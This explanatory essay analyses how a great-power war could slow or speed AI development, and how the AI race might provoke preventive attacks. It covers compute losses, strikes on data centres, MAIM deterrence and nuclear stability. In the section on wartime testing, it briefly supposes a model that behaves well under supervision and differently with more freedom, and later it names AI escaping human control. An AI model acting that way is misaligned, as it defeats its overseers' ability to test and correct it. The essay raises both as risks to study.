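Suppose the AI industry has one unit of compute and normally adds 1.5 units a year. After a year of peace it has 2.5 units. If a war cuts off 80% of new supply, the industry adds only 0.3 units and ends the year with 1.3, about half of what it would have had. Its compute has still grown by 30%, but at 0.3 units a year it would need five years to reach 2.5 units.

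The 80% loss is an assumption that allows for stockpiles, production in Arizona and other manufacturers. If the loss were 95%, the industry would end the year with less than 1.1 units instead of 1.3. Chips also fail, and if a tenth of the original stock broke down during the year, the 1.3 would fall to 1.2.

Better algorithms would make up for part of the loss. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. If that continued during the war, 1.3 units would be equivalent to 3.6 units at the old efficiency, compared with 7 in peacetime. The gain would probably shrink, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. AI systems that write code and help with research would keep running on the chips already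 installed, but they would compete for the same compute.

A government could also move chips from serving customers to research. If 40% of compute normally goes to research and a wartime government raises that to 80%, the industry would have 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 units for research after one year of war, compared with 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 in peacetime. So for about a year, mobilisation could offset the loss of new chips. But the gain can't be repeated, so after a second year research would have 1.28 units in war and 1.6 in peace, and the gap would keep growing. The armed forces would also want many of those chips for intelligence, planning and drones, and companies would lose the income from their customers.

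### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Installed chips are useful only if the data centres that house them survive. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and another drone struck close to one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in April a disruption at a second group of facilities in Bahrain took all of AWS's services there offline.

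In July the IRGC said it had attacked Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, some using backups.

Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't affect the others. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this protection fails when attacks damage several zones at once. Six months after cheap drones first hit its data centers, AWS still couldn't say when it would restore full service.

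The direct effect on AI was small, because the leading laboratories do most of their work elsewhere. The effect on future sites could be larger. The UAE has planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex, and OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it, but by September 2026 nobody had signed the lease. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. Most American AI data centres are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iran's drones. China and Russia could reach them with long-range missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks, but bombing the American mainland would risk nuclear retaliation.

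### How war has accelerated technology

German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938. The US Army took charge of building a bomb in June 1942, and its Manhattan Project built three new towns and tested a bomb in July 1945. Radar and penicillin also existed before the United States entered the war. The government paid to improve and mass-produce them faster than any company or university could have afforded to.

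Much of this research went through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the engineer Vannevar Bush ran. From 1940 to 1945, OSRD and its predecessor signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

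*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) measures how patenting changed after the OSRD contracts ended. It divides American patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compares clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. The clusters had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 those with the most OSRD funding were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. They fell soon afterwards, but by 1960 they were ten times the pre-war level.

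Continued government funding helped, but it doesn't explain the lasting growth. New companies and inventors moved to places where wartime research had concentrated and built on each other's work. The war also permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications.

The comparison between clusters is good evidence that wartime research changed where Americans invented things and what they invented. It is weaker evidence that the war increased invention overall, because the favoured places may have drawn some of their growth from others. Gross and Sampat partly addressed this by comparing countries, and found that American patenting in OSRD-funded technologies grew faster than foreign patenting after the war. But European and Japanese laboratories had suffered far more from the fighting, which could explain some of the difference.

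*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) examines six technologies that transformed the American economy: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. The armed forces were an early customer or sponsor of all six. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and defence still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960. These orders let manufacturers gain experience and cut costs long before civilian demand alone would have allowed it. The Korean War also led IBM to enter the commercial computer market.

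Ruttan's history can't show how quickly these technologies would have developed without military money, since he chose six successes and had no comparison group. A review article in the *Economics of Peace and Security Journal* called his research too casual to support his conclusions. Most of his examples also come from the Cold War, when the United States spent heavily on weapons while its factories and trade routes were safe. They are better evidence for the effect of military rivalry than of a great-power war.

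AI also has much less to gain from government money than physics had in 1940. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, so a few billion dollars made a large difference. Today, private companies already spend heavily on AI. TSMC alone plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, about 29 times the value of all the OSRD contracts. More money would help least with physical shortages. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* warns against applying the wartime model too freely to other problems.

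### Field's case that mobilisation lowered productivity

The economist Alexander Field challenges the belief that the Second World War made American industry more efficient. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. At those rates, productivity in 1948 was about a quarter lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

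US manufacturing productivity fell faster during the war itself, by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945 (Field 2023, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*). Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. Materials ran short, producers hoarded them, and assembly lines stopped and started. Enemy action also reduced supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, petroleum.

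Field accepts the usual reply that the cost of each aircraft or ship kept falling because workers learned quickly, but he points out that each new product reset costs. A factory might steadily reduce the cost of the B-24 bomber and then switch to the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Whether productivity rose depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth, which can't be determined from market prices. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were again making ordinary goods. He counts 1941 as a peacetime year because only about 5% of the period's defence spending had taken place by that December.

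Field says the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of this. The choice of years may also affect the result, since 1948 came soon after a difficult conversion back to civilian production. But similar losses of productivity followed other military build-ups. A 1946 government study found that output per worker in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and later work on Korea, Vietnam and the Reagan build-up found that productivity fell in the first years after military spending rose.

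Field's findings are compatible with Gross and Sampat's. The war accelerated a few technologies that the government chose to support and made most other production less efficient. In a new great-power war, AI would almost certainly be one of the chosen technologies, but the factories that make its chips would suffer from the shortages and stoppages that Field describes.

The loss of natural rubber in World War II is the closest parallel to losing Taiwan's chips. The United States built a large synthetic rubber industry in about three years. Replacing advanced fabs would probably take longer. Construction in Arizona now takes about 18 months to two years, according to TrendForce, but production starts well after that. TSMC finished the structure of its second fab there in 2025 and doesn't expect volume production until late 2027. Emergency money could shorten this, but TSMC has relied on staff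 from Taiwan to speed up the work, and a war would make it difficult to send them. American industry also had idle workers and factories in 1940, whereas customers have reportedly already booked the capacity of TSMC's next Arizona fabs.

### Who would control AI

An American president already has legal powers to direct AI companies in a war. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War, lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and allocate scarce materials. The government could use the act to demand first claim on new chips or data centre space. Taking over a company would be harder. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. China's leaders have no court that can overrule them in this way, and a 2010 law allows them to requisition civilian property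 for national defence.

OSRD is a milder model, in which companies and universities stay independent but work under government contracts. Many contractors kept the patents. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that the money went mainly to big business and a handful of universities. A chip shortage would make this concentration worse for AI. If the government had only enough compute for one or two large projects, the officials who allocated it would decide which laboratories stayed at the frontier.

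Concentrating AI development in a single national project could improve safety by ending the race among American companies. The project could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic competitor. But the race with the enemy would be more intense, and fewer people would be able to object to a bad decision.

Secrecy around AI would make it harder for a rival to steal a model, but also harder for independent researchers to find the model's faults. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, before their country was at war. When the CIA began its Corona spy-satellite programme in the late 1950s, its director ordered staff to pass on all details by word of mouth for several months, according to Ruttan. Secrets could still leak, as they did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb while working at Los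 Alamos.

### How carefully governments would build it

Militaries at war often use weapons before testing them properly. The United States tested its plutonium bomb in New Mexico but dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test, because the designers trusted its simpler mechanism and had no uranium to spare. The uranium bomb worked, but the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode. The navy had hardly tested the torpedo before the war because each one was expensive, and it took until late 1943 to correct the main faults.

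Combat exposed the torpedo's faults because its crews could see it miss, but it might not expose the most worrying faults in an AI system. A model could give good advice for months and fail only in an unusual situation, or behave well under close supervision and differently when it had more freedom. Commanders would have a strong reason to keep using a model that was helping them win, and a government at war would be short of the time and compute needed to test for rare failures.

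Military needs can also fix the design of a technology for decades. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. The first large American nuclear power station used the same type, and by the mid-1960s the industry had stopped experimenting with alternatives. Ruttan blames worries about safety, health and the environment for halting the industry's expansion in the late 1970s. Other designs might have faced similar opposition, but the industry had little chance to find out after the submarine reactor was chosen. A wartime AI programme could settle on whatever method gave the quickest military results, even if researchers could make another method safer.

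Wartime projects sometimes check for catastrophic risks. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it couldn't. But the calculation needed only a few people and didn't delay the bomb. A wartime AI programme would face a harder choice if a safety check took six months and commanders wanted the model at once.

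A war would almost certainly end cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China. In May 2026 the two countries agreed that safety measures mattered, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected them to hold their first official talks on AI that September. Such contacts are fragile even in peacetime. China suspended climate and military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Cooperation between allies might deepen, as it did in 1940, when British scientists brought the Americans a device that made compact, powerful radar possible. That would help the allies build AI faster, and perhaps more safely, but the opposing sides could not check what each other was building.

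### Short, long and nuclear wars

The compute example roughly compares different wars. The table starts with one unit of compute and assumes a constant peacetime supply of 1.5 units a year, for a total of 5.5 units after three years. It leaves out breakdowns and new fabs, and the damage figures are illustrative.

| Kind of war | Effect on compute | Units after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Short limited war, fabs soon reopen | 80% of new supply lost for three months | 5.2 |
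| Short limited war, fabs badly damaged | 80% lost for two years | 3.1 |
| Long conventional war | 80% lost for three years | 1.9 |
| Nuclear war | Half of existing compute destroyed, no new supply | 0.5 |

A short war that left Taiwan's fabs intact would delay the growth of compute by only about ten weeks. Fear of another war could then raise military spending on AI for years, so the war would probably speed up AI development in the long run. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the American space programme in a similar way, without any fighting.

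The chip shortage from a Taiwan war could last much longer than the fighting. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026), which draws on a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, says China plans for a quick win. If that plan succeeded, the United States could lose access to Taiwan's chip factories indefinitely. China might gain little from capturing the factories, because ASML and other foreign suppliers would probably stop maintaining their machines there.

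In a long conventional war over Taiwan, shifting chips to research would hide the effect on AI progress for about a year. After that, the chip shortage would slow progress more than mobilisation could speed it up, at least until new fabs opened elsewhere. Military use of AI would still spread, because governments would use the models they already had. AI could end up advancing more slowly and being used much less carefully.

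In a long war between Russia and NATO, Taiwan's fabs could keep running and shipping chips to the United States, so mobilisation might well speed up AI development. The main danger to the chip supply would be in the Netherlands, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines. Existing fabs could run for some time without new machines, but would need spare parts and engineers.

A nuclear war would set AI back the most. Even a few explosions could wreck power grids and ports, and drive investors and workers out of the remaining industrial centres. After a full exchange between the United States and Russia or China, survivors would need food and electricity long before they needed AI research. Copies of today's models and research papers would probably survive somewhere, so people wouldn't have to rediscover how to build AI, but rebuilding an industry that depends on thousands of specialised suppliers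 in many countries could take decades.

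## Could the competition over AI itself start a war?

The prospect of advanced AI could also help cause a great-power war. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless has a motive to attack while it still can, whatever the rival promises. This is the same commitment problem that can lead a declining state to attack a rising one, except that AI might shift power within months instead of decades.

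### The claims behind the argument

AI systems may eventually do AI research without human help, and each generation could then design a better one. The first state to reach this point might turn a small lead into superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. Its rival would see this coming and attack first. This argument depends on five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| What has to be true | What would count against it |
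|---|---|
| AI can give one state a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear power | The rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack and get past any defence |
| The leader gets there well before anyone else | Rivals stay close behind, or copy what the leader builds |
| The rival sees the danger in time to act | Progress is secret, or has no clear turning point |
| The rival expects the leader to use the advantage against it | The leader gives assurances that the rival believes |
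| An attack would stop the leader at a bearable cost | The leader recovers quickly, or the attack starts a nuclear war |

The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a few months could be enough once AI does the research at machine speed. They pointed out that most leading AI companies are planning for this. Those plans reflect the companies' hopes and don't show that it will work.

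Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, expects a slower change. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Scientists must still test discoveries and factories must still make new products, so a lead in software could take years to become a lead in weapons. AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics while chip factories remain slow to build, which fits his prediction that progress will be uneven.

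It is also unclear how China's leaders see the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely, because American laboratories probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But it also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

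Even if China's government expected the United States to build AGI first, it might not want to prevent that. Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist, suggests that China could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. Mueller's chapter is in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

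### RAND's estimate of the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the most systematic study of the question. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in his newsletter *Import AI 430*:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
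- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The risk of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. The risk is lower if armies and companies take years to adopt the technology, because a state that is behind can then hope to catch up.

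Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

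Let *p* be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Let *r* be the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and *q* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the government thinks nuclear war would be as bad as domination by its rival, and ignores smaller losses, an attack makes sense to it when *p* × *r* > *q*. The values of *r* and *q* below are only illustrations.

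| Kind of attack | Danger removed (*r*) | Chance of nuclear war (*q*) | Lowest *p* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Limited strikes on AI facilities | 40% | 15% | 38% |
| All-out attack on the rival's AI industry | 80% | 60% | 75% |

On these figures, a government would have to be fairly sure it was going to lose before it launched an all-out attack, but a slight suspicion would be enough for covert sabotage. War could therefore be unlikely and sabotage much more likely. Sabotage is still dangerous, because the victim might retaliate and the attacker might have underestimated *q*.

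The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know how valuable it was and could use it in an attack, so it would expect the attack to work better and its own losses to be smaller. A state that is about to lose the race has more reason to be desperate, but it would have to attack a stronger rival, with worse AI, on the basis of a guess about what AGI can do.

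Nuclear history only partly supports the finding. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government attacked. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. A state with the only AGI might likewise be willing to attack a weak country's AI programme, but it would have much more to fear from attacking China's, Russia's or America's.

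### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the danger is much greater. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the widely discussed *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They argued that no superpower would let a rival race for superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that kept control of the AI could dominate everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger.

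They therefore expect states to disable threatening AI projects, through anything from covert interference to physical damage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state refrains from bidding for dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

MAIM is partly a prediction about what governments will do and partly a proposal for how they could do it more safely. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments discuss which AI projects would provoke them, respond to those projects in steps that start small, and let each other verify what they are building. Under MAIM, a state threatens to interrupt a project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM's threat can therefore work even if the victim would never find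 out who was responsible.

Most of the objections come from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr later summarised their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile than this implies, because the most advanced work depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, chip supply chains are easy to disrupt, and most laboratories have weak security.

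Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did damage that lasted for months, but most customers moved their work elsewhere. An AI laboratory with several sites and copies of its models could do the same. Sabotage could probably delay an AI project, but it is less clear that it could stop one.

A government would also have to know when to act. Rehman and colleagues argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. They also argue that a vague threshold can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive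 it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by shutting down the power grid.

One weakness of that comparison is that outsiders can see a blackout but not how much of a laboratory's research is automated. Full automation could also arrive gradually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to MAIM. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections could help governments agree on an earlier threshold.

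The threat may not deter anyone, either. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might go ahead, but think the threat would still help. The state might choose a less alarming way to develop AI, or spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. Its rivals would also learn something about its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This reply is convincing if MAIM only has to steer AI development towards safer methods, but much less so if it has to stop a determined government.

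Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mutual assured destruction helped keep the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this instability with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it.

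They are right if governments are going to plan such attacks anyway. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks this way yet. American officials assume they will stay ahead, and most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. If so, an official policy of sabotage could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to control.

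### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

China and Russia have much less to fear from American AI if they can still destroy American cities, and the same is true in reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or shooting them down afterwards.

The hardest weapons to destroy are those that move. Submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks carry missiles around large areas of countryside. AI could make them easier to find by combining faint signals from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors faster than human analysts can. It might also break into the computers that control the weapons, or design a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any one invention than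 on how fast a state with superintelligence could keep producing new ones.

James Fearon, who developed the bargaining theory of war, argues against this in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He says nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade. Economic growth from AGI wouldn't change that. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

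To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 150 mobile launchers, and the results were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 22% (0.99^150). Even at 99.9% for each launcher, there would be a 14% chance that at least one survived.

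The results wouldn't really be independent, because a single error in the targeting software might save many launchers and a single successful cyberattack might disable many. Fearon thinks states can reduce the danger of a cyberattack by separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and by using codes that exist only on paper. He also notes that an attacker could cut an enemy's communications only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

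The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random and using AI to deceive the enemy's AI. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer. If the oceans did become transparent, a colleague of Fearon's suggested, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) describes a RAND study whose recommendations to the American military include using AI for deception, which makes sense only if forces will still be able to hide.

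A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. If a defence had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 incoming warheads, it would stop all of them only 36% of the time. Attackers can add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. They can also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon expects better defences to lead to more weapons of this kind.

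His argument has limits, which he partly acknowledges. He has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, including those of enemy leaders, though he doesn't expect this. He also assumes that a state has arranged its nuclear forces to survive an attack. China's forces are smaller than America's or Russia's, and its missile submarines are fewer and noisier than American ones, so it has the most reason of the three to worry.

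The remaining disagreement is mostly about time. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to produce breakthroughs faster than a rival can respond. Fearon replies that a brilliant design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions before it becomes a working weapon. The defender faces delays too, but it can send more submarines to sea or spread out its launchers sooner than the attacker can build a new network of sensors. The attacker must also find nearly all of the defender's weapons, because a few surviving ones would be enough to retaliate. A reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power is therefore unlikely, at least for many years after AGI.

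AI could still increase the danger even if it didn't make a first strike reliable. If a leader thought that AI had made the other side's weapons somewhat more vulnerable, then in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Fearon considers this more likely than a planned surprise attack. He also warns that states would probably build more nuclear weapons to restore their deterrents, which would be expensive and could bring new risks. AI could matter sooner in conventional war, for example by helping China attack American bases at the start of a war over Taiwan.

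### Wars over mistaken beliefs

A government could start a war over AI because of a mistaken belief about it. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that peace depends more on what leaders expect from AGI, and how soon, than on what it can really do. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because its leaders believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Intelligence about a secret AI project could be just as wrong, and software is easier to hide than a weapons factory.

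Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI completely might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Nuclear weapons weaken the parallel, because China's leaders would risk nuclear retaliation within the hour if they attacked the United States, and Japan's leaders faced no such risk.

A little evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively people would respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought the first state to have AGI would gain a major advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises can't show that a real president would follow such advice.

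This creates a dilemma for people who want governments to take AI seriously. Clark noted that officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be better prepared for it, but RAND's analysis suggests they may also be more willing to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to fight over it, but they are also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

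Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make mistakes more likely. In the collection that includes Mueller's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and security, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but racing governments have strong reasons to keep secrets.

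### Promises of restraint

One way to prevent an attack is to persuade the rival that it would be safe even if it lost the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that AI makes worse.

One difficulty is known as the power-shift problem. A promise the United States makes today has to hold when the country is far more powerful, and a penalty that looks large now might look trivial then. If AI made the economy ten times larger, for example, a trillion-dollar penalty would hurt only about a tenth as much. Other countries might also have lost the ability to punish a broken promise by then.

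The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and even before then might behave differently once domination looked easy. No leader has ever had that much power, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how one would use it.

Governments often try to prove their sincerity by making a sacrifice, but this works badly for a promise to use AI peacefully. Suppose a peaceful United States would gain 20 from developing AI undisturbed, and an aggressive one would gain 100 because it would go on to dominate its rivals. A peaceful government would give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would give up the same amount and break its promise later, so rivals couldn't tell from the sacrifice which kind they faced.

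The penalty has to depend on what the government does later. One of Patell and Guest's ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country outside US control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as the attack. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal national security policy.

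They also consider building AI that refuses to help attack other countries. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify both that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike.

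None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain it was about to lose. But Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse it. Suppose Chinese leaders put those chances at 60%, 70% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a 38% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage and abuses it, just enough to justify limited strikes in the earlier table. If American restraint cut the last figure from 90% to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 25%, which would no longer justify limited strikes but would still justify covert sabotage, since that required only 5%.

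### Preparing to survive an attack

The other main remedy is to make an attack less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI. Under their plan, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The plan doesn't try to slow AI down.

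Protection has an advantage over promises, because a rival doesn't need to trust the United States to see that an attack would probably fail. In the table's terms, protection lowers *r*, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. If limited strikes removed only 10% of the danger instead of 40%, a rival couldn't justify a 15% risk of nuclear war, whatever it believed. Spreading data centres over more sites, keeping spare capacity and improving computer security would all help. But the costs are immediate, and Karl Mueller warns that attackers can look for any part of the system left unprotected.

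Mazarr proposes a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. The promises would be weak on their own, but these protections would make breaking them less tempting.

These plans conflict directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because mutual vulnerability stops a bid for dominance. Karl Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the possible ways to reassure China. A rival that saw the United States building heavily protected data centres might attack before they were finished. Gradual protection against accidents, criminals and minor sabotage would be less alarming than a sudden effort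 to make one huge project invulnerable.

Protecting each side's nuclear deterrent seems safer than protecting AI projects alone. A government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fear a rival's AI, whether or not its fears about AGI are correct. But without arms control, a rival can easily mistake new missiles and submarines for preparations to attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker, the United States would also have to accept that peace could depend on China's ability to survive an American attack.

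## How war forecasts shape decisions to race or slow down

A government that expects a great-power war could build advanced AI as fast as possible, to deter its rival or win the war. It could instead hold back, because a race might help cause the war it fears. To choose between these, the government must also judge how much racing would raise or lower the chance of war.

### The case for racing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

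Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four beliefs: AGI is possible soon, the country that controls it could dominate the others, it matters enormously which country that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Someone who holds all four and also expects a war has a strong reason to hurry.

Supporters of racing argue that it can help with safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a large lead over its rival could use part of that lead to make AI safe, which it could not do if the two were level. Researchers may also need to study powerful models, because safety methods that work on weak models can fail on stronger ones.

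A large lead might even prevent war by leaving the rival no hope of winning. The closest historical test, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, offers mixed evidence. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and kept working on his own bomb.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four beliefs for the sake of argument and still think racing is a mistake. Besides preventive war, the risks they list are AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI by the people who control it, a gradual handover of power to machines, and a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse. Better alignment methods would directly address only the risk of AI escaping human control.

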